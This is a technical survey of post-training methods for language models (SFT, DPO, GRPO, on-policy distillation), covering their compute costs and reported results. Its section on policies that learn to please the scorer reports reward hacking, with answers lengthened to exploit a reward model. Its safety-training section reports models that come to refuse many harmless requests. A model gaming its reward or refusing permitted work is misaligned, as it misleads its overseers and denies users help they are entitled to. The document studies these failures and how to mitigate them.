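Training for helpfulness, tone and safety relies on judgements such as whether an answer is tactful or a refusal is justified. These have to come from people or, to some extent, other models, because a program cannot make them. SFT, DPO and GRPO need these judgements in different forms and at different times.

### Written answers, judged pairs or a scorer that keeps running

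A lab can collect the written answers for SFT and the judged pairs for DPO before training starts. GRPO needs a score for every rollout, and the policy generates the rollouts during training. With 10,000 prompts and groups of eight, there are 80,000 answers, far too many for people to score. The lab therefore uses either a reward model, which gives each answer a number after one forward pass, or a judge, a language model that writes out its assessment.

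A frozen reward model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB of memory at 16-bit precision. GRPO with adapters on a 7-billion-parameter policy needs about 21 GB, so together they need about 37 GB, too much for a 32 GB card. If the reward model is as large as the policy, scoring eight answers adds $16NL$ operations to the $64NL$ to $96NL$ that GRPO already needs.

Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, timed scoring by a program and by a model while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The first phase used mathematics problems that a program could check. The second added about 1,000 exam questions whose answers they withheld, so a model had to do the scoring. The trial therefore measures how replacing the program with a model affects the time taken, but not how well a model learns preferences.

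| | Reward model | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a small trained output layer | Qwen3-4B |
| GPUs in the second phase | 5, one of them for the scorer | 4, shared in turns |
| Preparing the scorer | 2.6 h | Included below |
| First phase | 6.5 h | 6.3 h |
| Second phase | 9.9 h | 10.0 h |
| Total | 19.0 h | 16.3 h |

Excluding preparation, the run with the reward model used at least 76 GPU-hours and the run with the judge used 65. The reward model's weights take about 15 GB, so most of the memory on its 96 GB card was unused. Running the models in turn on the same cards avoids that waste.

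The judge generated little text because it assessed eight answers at a time. Keeping its scores calibrated took more work, because the policy generated 57,600 answers only to track how its output was changing, compared with 37,120 unlabelled answers for training. Answer length probably affected running time more than the scorer did. A method without a reward model or judge took 7.0 hours for the second phase when its answers to the unlabelled questions averaged 553 tokens, and 10.6 hours when they averaged 2,244.

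### Offline, refreshed and online training on the same model

A lab can also use a reward model to make DPO pairs. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the best and worst become the pair. Offline DPO does this once, before training, while online DPO does it at every update. Refreshed, or semi-online, DPO falls between the two, sending new weights to the inference engine only every few updates.

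*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these versions with GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The experiments used 1,000 real user requests, an 8-billion-parameter reward model and up to 1,500 updates. The scores below are win rates on two sets of requests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, according to two judge models. The AlpacaEval scores correct for answer length.

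| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO refreshed every 5 updates | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

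Refreshing every 10 updates gave 93 to 97 per cent of online DPO's advantage over offline DPO in three of the four columns, but only 39 per cent in the last. Online DPO and GRPO both did clearly better than offline DPO. Which of the two did better depends on the judge and the test, so the trial gives no strong reason to prefer either.

The pattern was the same on mathematics problems with a checker. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 47.4 per cent to 53.7 with offline DPO, 58.9 with pairs refreshed every 100 updates, 58.7 with online DPO and 58.1 with GRPO. On the user requests, training was too unstable when pairs were refreshed only every 100 updates. There, 100 updates meant about three passes over the 1,000 prompts, whereas the mathematics set was far larger.

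DPO training often diverged suddenly, though raising a small constant in the Adam optimiser made this less frequent. On mathematics, online DPO could collapse into very short answers unless the reference model was updated too. Updating the reference model means that its log-probabilities can't all be computed before training.

### Why refreshed pairs work, and what they save

Ten updates change a policy only slightly, so pairs from ten updates ago still resemble its current answers. Fixed pairs go out of date, as fixed RFT answers do. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) adds that refreshed pairs can reveal ranking errors that fixed pairs miss.

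*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. If each batch is large enough, an update makes good answers more common in the next batch, which makes the following update more accurate. For example, if the starting model gives an excellent answer 1 per cent of the time, 8 per cent of groups of eight answers contain one. If early training raises the rate to 10 per cent, 57 per cent of new groups contain one, but a fixed dataset from the starting model stays at 8 per cent. Refreshing the data cannot help with answers that the model never produces.

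Refreshed DPO generates as many answers as online DPO. With 32 prompts per update, 1,500 updates make 48 passes over the 1,000 prompts. At eight answers per prompt, offline DPO would need 8,000 answers and both other versions 384,000. The savings are elsewhere:

- DPO trains on two of the eight answers. Including a reward model as large as the policy, that takes $48NL$ operations per prompt, against at least $80NL$ for GRPO.
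- The engine can generate the answers for ten updates together, 2,560 instead of 256, which uses the GPU better.
- The trainer and the engine exchange weights a tenth as often.

The last point determined the design of *CoRe* (2026), a system that rewrites search queries for a video platform and retrains every week. Transferring the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model takes seconds, but a week's training has tens of thousands of updates, and 20,000 transfers at two seconds each would take about 11 hours. The system therefore builds its preference pairs in phases and trains on only the best and worst answers.

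Old answers harm DPO less than ordinary GRPO because DPO's loss does not assume that the current policy generated them. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO. Accuracy on mathematics fell significantly when they generated answers every 64 updates instead of every update, even though the total number of answers stayed the same. They restored accuracy by regularly replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and clipping each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss. With both changes, accuracy after 1,600 updates was 59.3 per cent, the same as with new answers at every update.

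With the same changes, offline training on a fixed dataset can match online training. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, online training on general instructions gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training, but online GRPO took over 12 times as long as offline GRPO. With the modified loss, offline training took about twice as long as it had without it, but matched the online result and was still over six times as fast as online GRPO.

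This worked only if the answers were reasonably likely under the starting model. Training on the least likely quarter of answers, where the average probability per token was below about 0.7, gave significantly worse results. A lab can measure how likely the answers in a public dataset are with one forward pass per answer.

In a smaller trial, *SAGA* (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to write Icelandic, with a grammar parser providing the reward. GRPO and an online form of DPO each took 4.8 hours. An offline variant of DPO took an estimated 25th of that time, about 12 minutes, and scored higher than GRPO on new prompts (0.77 against 0.62). Ordinary offline DPO did worse than GRPO, with 60 per cent of its outputs parsing correctly against 75 per cent for GRPO, so the variant's lead must come from its other changes.

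### Safety training

A safety-trained model can fail by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of failure for Qwen3-8B. The first column of figures gives the average across three sets of harmful requests.

| Training | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
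|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 0.4 |
| SFT on plain refusals | 18.1 | 37.6 |
| SFT on the model's own safe answers (ThinkSafe) | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 23.2 | 2.0 |
| GRPO | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| SFT and GRPO | 16.1 | 1.6 |
| GRPO with written safe answers (Beacon) | 2.1 | 1.2 |

GRPO did poorly because half of the groups of eight answers contained only unsafe ones, and the rewards in those groups gave the policy no direction. If the objective also rewards variety, as it often does, the policy can learn to give more varied unsafe answers.

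Chen and colleagues' method, Beacon, adds an SFT loss on a written safe answer to each harmful prompt. In one test, this raised the share of safe rollouts from 24 to 50 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 10.2 to 14.4 per cent. Those refusals fell to 1.2 per cent when training rewarded usefulness on harmless prompts and penalised drift from the original model only on those prompts.

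Most of Beacon's improvement does not require reinforcement learning. ThinkSafe, which supplied Beacon's written answers, achieved 85 per cent of Beacon's reduction in harmful answers with SFT alone, and 62 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model. Labs with little GPU time therefore have reason to try good SFT data first.

The choice of training examples strongly affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) trained five models using SFT on refusals alone. Three were refusing over 80 per cent of harmless requests within 10 updates, and the other two took 30 updates to reach that level. Mixing in ordinary helpful answers reduced refusals of harmless requests to between 14 and 23 per cent, while the models still refused 90 to 93 per cent of harmful ones.

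DPO can make refusals more selective, but it sometimes makes their wording worse. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, adding DPO after SFT reduced the share of harmless requests refused to 11 per cent, and the model still refused every harmful one. But 94 to 95 per cent of its refusals were of low linguistic quality, whereas up to 45 per cent had been of medium or high quality after SFT alone. As with the clause lists, the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it does not directly reward fluent Hausa.

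### How to divide a budget for labels

Human labels cost far more than the computation for SFT or DPO. At the rates Wang and colleagues estimated, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 DPO pairs costs about $3 in GPU time. Labelling those pairs costs about $10 if a model does it and $5,000 to $10,000 if people do.

With adapters and eight rollouts, GRPO takes four to seven times as much computation per prompt as DPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that would cost about $0.001 to $0.002 per prompt, at least as much as a machine-made label, even before counting the added cost of slow generation.

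Wang and colleagues also tested how to divide a fixed number of examples between SFT and a second stage of DPO or GRPO. They gave SFT 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the examples in tests on mathematics, instruction-following, summarisation and helpfulness. With 5,000 to 15,000 examples and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, scores on most tasks stayed within 10 per cent of the best across 55 to 75 per cent of the possible range of SFT shares.

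However, ten per cent is a generous margin. If the best split scores 80, a score of 72 still qualifies, and many differences between training methods are smaller than that. A wide range of qualifying splits can also mean that training has little effect. On helpfulness, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 2.0 before training and 2.3 after, so almost any split came close to the best.

A split chosen on a small model usually worked well for larger ones. Wang and colleagues tried the five splits on the smallest model in a family and chose the middle of the range that worked. On larger models, this choice scored within 5 per cent of the best in 94 per cent of cases, and within 10 per cent in 97 per cent. An equal split was much less reliable. For Llama models trained on helpfulness, it scored within 5 per cent of the best in only 20 per cent of cases, compared with 95 per cent for the split chosen on the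 small model.

The search is also cheap. Trying all five splits on a 1-billion-parameter model with 10,000 examples took about 100 GPU-minutes, or $2.10, the same as one run on an 8-billion-parameter model. Trying all five on the larger model would have taken 500 GPU-minutes.

A lab that has free labels and is short only of GPU time has less freedom in how it splits its budget between SFT and DPO. DPO takes more GPU time per example, so shifting the budget towards it greatly reduces the number of examples. When Wang and colleagues fixed GPU time instead of the number of labels, only one split on mathematics came within 10 per cent of the best for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a quarter of the possible splits did. The best split was the same at every size, so a lab could still use a small model to find it.

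### When the policy learns to please the scorer

A serious weakness of cheap scorers is that training also rewards answers that exploit their mistakes. In the runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, answers to user requests grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. Training on those requests alone also lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. This happened with online DPO, so replacing GRPO with DPO does not remove the problem.

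In safety training, a model can score well by refusing too many requests. When Chen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model with GRPO, harmful answers fell from 52 to 13 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.4 to 25.6 per cent. Testing only harmful requests would have hidden this increase and made the training look like a clear success.

The evidence from *SAGA* is weaker. GRPO raised the success rate on the parser used for the reward, while the rate on an independent parser fell below the untrained model's. But on the independent parser, GRPO's rate was 74.8 per cent on 400 texts, against 76.5 for ordinary DPO, a gap that chance could easily explain.

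Mixing in problems whose answers a program can check helps. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on user requests and mathematics together, accuracy on MATH500 reached 57.3 per cent, and the AlpacaEval score was 65.6, slightly above the 62.8 from user requests alone. When they trained on mathematics first, later training on user requests cut MATH500 accuracy to 33.3 per cent.

Independent evaluation can show whether a gain is real. Chen and colleagues trained with one reward model, measured safety with a different model, and also had people assess the answers. For each of the nine versions of Qwen3-8B, the human and automatic error rates differed by at most 2.1 percentage points, and Beacon was the safest by both measures.

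A lab can also give uncertain scores less influence. Lee and colleagues used a small set of answers with known results to turn each of the judge's assessments into a range of plausible scores. When comparing two answers, they multiply the difference between the midpoints of their ranges by

$$\frac{\lambda}{h_i + h_j + \lambda}$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are half the widths of the two ranges and $\lambda$ is a constant. In one group, a correct answer had a wide range whose midpoint was just below the group average, so ordinary scoring would have made it less likely. The weighting gave it a small positive advantage instead.

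Models trained this way averaged 56.6 per cent on three general tests, close to the 57.8 per cent from training with the real answers. The reward-model method, which also adjusted for uncertainty, averaged 50.0 per cent. Lee and colleagues ran each of their own settings only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

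## Experiments in learning from a larger model instead of a reward

Rewards and preference labels usually apply to a whole answer. A lab with access to a stronger language model can often do without them. The stronger model (the teacher) can write solutions for the small model (the student) to copy. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores every token of an answer the student wrote.

### SFT on a teacher's solutions

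The teacher first writes a solution to each prompt. The lab can discard the solutions that a checker marks wrong, then train the student on the rest with the ordinary SFT loss. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, writing the solutions takes a third more operations than training on them. A lab can skip writing them by using a public collection such as OpenThoughts-3, which contains solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

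The weakness is that the student trains only on text the teacher would write. A strong teacher would almost never write "7 × 12 = 74" in the pen problem, so its solutions do not show the student how to recover from that mistake. Such errors can build up over a long answer.

### Scoring every token

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, describes a procedure with four steps:

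1. The student generates an answer, as in GRPO.
2. The teacher processes the finished answer in one forward pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each of the student's tokens.
3. The trainer compares the two models' log-probabilities, token by token.
4. The update makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

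The loss at token $t$ is

$$\ell_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. The trainer uses $-\ell_t$ as the token's advantage. Averaged over the tokens the student might generate next, $\ell_t$ is the KL divergence between the two models.

Suppose the student writes "84 − 15 = 79", giving "84" a probability of 0.5 and "79" a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.98 and 0.01. The advantages are +0.67 for "84" and −3.40 for "79", so the update reinforces the correct step and discourages the mistake. GRPO gave every token in the matching rollout the same advantage, −0.58.

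A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per answer, but the teacher supplies a number for every token, so the information can grow with the answer's length. Many of these numbers are close to zero because the teacher and student agree on most tokens, but the others show where the reasoning went wrong. The student can also learn from a single answer, an unfinished answer, or a problem it always gets wrong.

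Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher's performance in under 10 steps. Distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, and the lab estimates that it took 50 to 100 times less computation overall. That estimate excludes the computation needed to train the teacher, which a developer can avoid only if someone else has already released a suitable one.

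Distillation saves computation because it needs far fewer answers than GRPO, even though each answer takes more computation. The student needs $8NL$ operations to generate an answer and train on it, and a teacher four times as large needs another $8NL$ to score it. The total is $16NL$, compared with $8NL$ to $12NL$ for a GRPO rollout.

### The comparison on Qwen3-8B

The best-known figures comparing the compute used by distillation and reinforcement learning come from two sets of experiments. The Qwen team reported its figures in GPU-hours in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Thinking Machines Lab quoted those figures, then ran its own distillation experiment and counted operations instead of hours.

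| Measured by | Training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen team | SFT on teacher solutions | 55.0 | Not reported |
| | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 17,920 |
| | SFT, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 1,800 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | SFT on 400,000 prompts | 60 | Not reported |
| | SFT, then on-policy distillation | 70 | Not reported |
| | SFT on 2 million prompts | About 70 (extrapolated) | Not run |

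AIME is a mathematics competition. The GPU-hours exclude the initial SFT. Distillation scored 6.8 points higher than reinforcement learning and used a tenth of the GPU time. With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 90.0 per cent of the problems at least once both before and after reinforcement learning, and 93.3 per cent after distillation. That difference is only one problem out of 30, but the lack of improvement from reinforcement learning matches what Chaudhry found with GRPO.

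Thinking Machines Lab did not run reinforcement learning for this comparison. Its distillation run took about 150 steps. The lab compared it with continuing SFT until the model reached the same score, which it estimated would take 2 million prompts. The claimed saving depends on which work counts:

| Saving | Work counted for SFT | Work counted for distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | Training the student | The student's work and the teacher's scoring |
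| 18 times | Training the student | The student's work only |
| 30 times | Training the student and writing the solutions | The student's work and the teacher's scoring |

The 9-fold figure applies to a team that already has the solutions, and the 30-fold figure to one that would have to generate them. The lab estimates an 18-fold saving in GPU-hours, because a GPU can score many tokens in parallel. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the student still has to generate its answers, which is slow.

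All three figures depend on the extrapolation to 2 million prompts. They also leave out the SFT on the first 400,000 prompts, which took more than twice as many operations as the distillation run, even without counting those the teacher used to write the training data. The lab counted the teacher's operations in distillation as if it had used Qwen3-32B, but it used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. Counting the smaller teacher would raise the 9-fold reduction to about 15-fold.

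### Scoring the answers in advance

Standard on-policy distillation needs the teacher throughout the run. *Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) removes that requirement. After SFT on the teacher's solutions, the student writes one answer to each prompt, and the teacher scores every token once. Training then uses the saved answers and scores, so all the GPUs can be used to train the student.

| Student and teacher | AIME 2024 after SFT | Standard distillation | GPU-hours | Lightning OPD | GPU-hours |
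|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 65.4 | 72 | 68.1 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Qwen3-32B | 63.7 | 68.5 | 120 | 69.9 | 30 |

For the larger student, the 30 GPU-hours include 10 for generating answers, 4 for scoring them and 16 for training, but not the SFT stage. The 1.4-point lead is less than half a problem on a 30-problem test, so the two methods are best treated as equally accurate. Fixed answers probably work here because the student changes only modestly in 150 steps.

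The same teacher should write the SFT solutions and score the answers. When Wu and colleagues used Qwen3-32B for the solutions but QwQ-32B for the scores, accuracy fell by 6.8 points with Lightning OPD and 3.7 with the standard method. A lab that starts from a public set of solutions should therefore find out which model wrote them.

Reported GPU time varies widely, even for students of the same size. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) stopped its runs after 60 steps to keep full distillation of Qwen3-8B-Base within seven days on eight A100s. That limit equals 1,344 GPU-hours, 11 times what Wu and colleagues report for 150 steps. Answers could be up to 16,384 tokens long. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter student on only the first 256 tokens of each answer took 2.4 GPU-hours.

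Saved scores can also fail on other tasks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation*, confirmed the result on mathematics with Qwen3-4B-Base. Lightning OPD averaged 59.2 per cent on two years of AIME problems after 8 GPU-hours of training, against 58.4 per cent after 94 hours for the standard method. They then trained the same model to answer questions by searching for information over several turns, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher:

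| Training | Average F1 on five tests | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 45.2 | – |
| Standard distillation | 48.4 | 146.0 |
| Lightning OPD | 42.1 | 13.6 |
| DistOPD | 49.5 | 13.8 |

Here Lightning OPD made the model worse than SFT alone. One likely reason is that it saves only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. If the student gave that token 0.9 and the teacher 0.6, training lowers the student's probability, but the saved data doesn't show which other tokens should become more likely. The student can match the saved number by becoming less certain in general, and its predictions did become much flatter. Sun and colleagues' remedy, DistOPD, saves the probabilities of several likely tokens at selected positions, and the saved data stayed below 8 GiB. They tested only this student.

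### Reusing rollouts

In *REVO*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the teacher running but made ten updates from each batch of answers. Simply repeating the updates did not help. At each position in a stored answer, their method draws 16 possible next tokens from the current student and has the teacher score them. This gives up-to-date scores without generating a new answer. The method also gives more weight to positions where the gap between student and teacher varies most across the candidate tokens.

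With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 29.6 per cent on six mathematics tests after 50 rounds of generation, compared with 27.3 per cent after 200 rounds of standard distillation. Training time on four A100s fell by less, from 10 hours to about 5.5, because the extra updates and scoring also take time. Generation took about 70 per cent of each step in the standard method, so a lab with a faster inference engine would probably save less time.

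### Self-distillation without a separate teacher

A model can also act as its own teacher if it sees something the student does not. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen copy of the starting model both the problem and a worked solution, while the student saw only the problem. The student wrote an answer, and training moved its predictions at each token towards those of the copy. For a student's answer $\hat{y}$ and a worked solution $y^*$, the loss is

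$$\frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat{y}|} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)$$

This version compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which takes more memory than scoring only the chosen token. With LoRA, the frozen copy needs no extra weights. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions. For GRPO and self-distillation, it shows the best score during training.

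| Model | Before | SFT | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 64.8 |

Self-distillation used one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. Self-distillation beat GRPO by less than one point on the two larger models, so its main advantage is that it needs less compute. SFT on the same worked solutions made all three models worse, probably because the solutions were concise and taught the models to reason more briefly.

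*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for models that reason at length. Self-distillation lowered the average score of all five models trained on mathematics. The largest loss was for Qwen3-1.7B, the model that gained most in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. Its score fell from 37.2 to 30.8 per cent, a relative drop of 17 per cent.

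The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the student wrote its answers differently during training. Zhao and colleagues switched off its long reasoning mode, while Kaur and colleagues left it on. When Kaur and colleagues also switched it off for Qwen3-4B, the model's score stayed about the same instead of falling (59.1 per cent before training and 59.0 after).

A teacher that has seen the solution has little need to reconsider, so it gives low scores to words such as "wait" and "hmm", and the student learns to check its work less often. Performance suffered mainly when the models could write 32,000 tokens or more. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better. The problem comes from showing the teacher the solution, not from distillation itself. Qwen3-1.7B improved from 37.2 to 39.2 per cent with Qwen3-8B as an ordinary teacher, but fell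 to 35.0 per cent when that teacher also saw the solution.

Distillation from an earlier copy of the student can also repair damage from SFT. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, which lowered the model's instruction-following score from 85 to 79 per cent. Distillation from the original model then raised that score to 83 per cent, and the score on questions about the documents rose from 36 to 41 per cent.

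### When a stronger teacher does not help

A teacher's test scores do not reliably predict how much a student will learn from it. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model with two teachers. When the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, a version of the student with further reinforcement learning, the student closed more than 80 per cent of the gap between their scores. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B but did not improve the student at all. It had been trained on the same data as the student, so it may have had little new to teach.

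Differences in style between teacher and student can also limit how much the student learns. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned less from the standard Qwen3-4B than from a 4-billion-parameter base model trained with GRPO, although the two teachers had broadly similar scores. The GRPO model's likely next tokens overlapped more with the student's. A lab can measure this overlap on a few answers before it pays for a full run. If the overlap is low, SFT on the teacher's solutions can raise it. In one test, SFT on 200,000 such solutions made the later distillation clearly more effective. Generating the solutions adds to the cost.

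The student also probably won't surpass its teacher, because the loss rewards agreement with the teacher rather than correct answers. A student that is already better in some respects can get worse. When Li and colleagues used JustRL-1.5B as the student and the 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher, the student lost nearly everything it had gained from reinforcement learning, although the teacher's scores were slightly higher. GRPO with a checker doesn't have this limit, so a lab that wants a student better than its teacher may still need GRPO after distillation.

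The teacher's scores also become less useful late in a long answer, where the student's text may be unlike anything the teacher would write. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens of a student's answer, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. When it took over after 16,000 tokens, the advantage was only 2 points. Training worked best when answers were limited to about 3,000 to 7,000 tokens, while limits of 10,000 and 15,000 made it unstable. Shorter answers also take less compute to generate.

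### Memory, tokenisers and licences

A 32-billion-parameter teacher takes 64 GB in 16-bit precision, which is most of an 80 GB card, and the student needs memory too. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) used eight H100s for a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. For students of 4 and 8 billion parameters with a 30-billion-parameter teacher, it used four servers with eight H100s each. A lab with one or two GPUs can choose a smaller teacher, or score the answers in advance and remove the teacher from memory.

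Token-by-token scoring also requires the two models to split text in the same way. If the student writes "69" as one token and the teacher's vocabulary splits it into "6" and "9", their probabilities can't be compared directly. Most of these trials avoided the problem by taking both models from the same family. Even then, Yang and colleagues had to correct a mismatch in the tokens that mark the end of an answer. The method also needs the teacher's probabilities. These are always available from a model with downloadable weights, but often not from a commercial service. SFT needs only the teacher's text, so the two models can use different tokenisers.

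Licence terms can rule out a teacher that is technically suitable. Some commercial providers forbid customers from using a model's output to train competing models, and this ban can cover both written solutions and scores. The Qwen3 models in most of these experiments have an Apache 2.0 licence, which contains no such restriction.

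## What whole projects have cost

The best-known prices for training small models come from individual projects, not controlled trials. Each is what one team spent to get one result, so it can't be used to estimate how often another lab would succeed with the same budget. Some prices include only the run that produced the final model, while others include every job the team submitted.

### Tina, for $9 or $798

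In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO, rank-32 adapters and four rollouts per prompt. They used two L40S GPUs at their university and priced them at the cloud rate of about $1 per GPU-hour. Their best model averaged 50.6 per cent on six mathematics and science tests, up from 41.2 before training.

| What the price covers | Training | Evaluation | Total |
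|---|---|---|---|
| The best checkpoint | $8 | $1 | $9 |
| The full run, with every checkpoint tested | $14 | $17 | $31 |
| All five main models | $213 | $62 | $275 |
| Every experiment in the paper | $510 | $288 | $798 |

The best checkpoint, or saved version of the model, came at step 450 of 875, but the team could only identify it by testing the others. The $9 is therefore the price of repeating the run when you already know where to stop. For a lab using the same recipe on its own data, $31 is more realistic.

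Choosing the best checkpoint by its test scores also exaggerates the improvement. The 17 checkpoints averaged 46.0 per cent, and the score had fallen to 43.1 only 50 steps after the best checkpoint. Even if the differences between checkpoints were due to chance, the best of 17 would typically score about 3.4 points above the average.

The starting model's score is uncertain too. When Wang, Asilis and colleagues averaged ten attempts at each of the three smallest tests, the starting model's six-test average rose from 41.2 to 44.5. The average for one trained model, Tina-DeepScaleR, fell from 48.4 to 47.7 under the same method, so its improvement over the starting model shrank from 7.2 points to 3.2. They did not repeat the tests for the $9 model. The extra testing cost $110, 12 times that model's headline price.

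Skipping evaluation would be risky, though. Tina-DeepScaleR's score peaked at step 1,000 and had fallen to 34.5 per cent by step 2,500, well below the starting model's score.

The paper also claims a 260-fold cost reduction, based on $14 for a full Tina run and an estimated $3,629 for DeepScaleR, which trained every weight of the same starting model. Open-RS, which also trained every weight and supplied the data for the best Tina model, cost $42, only three times as much as Tina. These figures exclude evaluation.

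### Two projects on a single GPU

Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, limited each GRPO run to 24 hours on one A40, which cost about $7.20, compared with $4.71 for PocketRL's run. They trained five models with adapters of rank 8, 64 and 256. At rank 256, two general instruction models and DeepScaleR improved on MATH500 during training, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B got worse. They conclude that cheap reinforcement learning helps general models but can damage specialised ones.

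Their final tests on competition problems support this less well. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

| Model | AIME 2024, before | After | AMC 2023, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 28.9 | 40.0 | 58.8 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2.5 | 2.5 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 3.8 | 4.8 | 22.2 | 18.9 |
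| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.4 | 8.5 | 46.9 | 48.3 |

Only DeepScaleR clearly improved, and it had already had $3,629 worth of reinforcement learning on mathematics, so it is hardly a general model. Some of its improvement may come from learning to finish sooner, because its answers initially averaged about 3,150 tokens, close to the training limit of 3,584. Wang, Asilis and colleagues measured 37.0 per cent on AIME 2024 for the same starting model with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

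The two instruction models' scores changed by no more than 0.1 points on any competition test, even with 8 or 16 attempts per problem. That is odd because both models had improved on MATH500, and it makes me wonder whether the final tests loaded the adapters.

A UCLA thesis, *An Improved Post-Training Framework for Small Language Models*, used GRPO to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct multiplication on one A100 through Google Colab. With the best of five LoRA models, accuracy rose from 0 to 92 per cent on pairs of four-digit numbers and from 0 to 69 per cent on five-digit pairs. The plain GRPO run became unstable and stopped improving on harder problems. It helped to remove the drift penalty for groups whose answers all scored the same, and to choose more problems at the limit of the model's current ability. The best model's cost should arguably include the plain run that exposed these failures.

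### Projects that combined SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning

Siri's *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes how one researcher at the company Pluralis trained Llama-3.2-1B on a single server of eight 40 GB A100s "in a matter of weeks". The first stage, called mid-training, continued pretraining on text rich in reasoning and raised accuracy on GSM8K from 2 to 34 per cent. SFT and a variant of DPO then raised it to 37 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 72 per cent. SFT mainly improved instruction-following, which rose from 15 to 46 per cent on a standard test.

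Siri doesn't report GPU-hours or price, but the operation count gives a rough minimum. Mid-training processed 140 billion tokens and SFT about 10 billion. At 40 per cent of peak speed, processing them takes about 2,500 GPU-hours, or 13 days on the server. Reinforcement learning reportedly took longer than the other three stages together, which would bring the total to at least 5,000 GPU-hours, but the same report calls mid-training the most time-consuming stage.

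Memory limits also forced the project to drop long examples from the preference data. With a reference model loaded, the preference stage could handle only 8,192 tokens instead of the recipe's 24,576. Computing the reference log-probabilities in advance might have avoided this.

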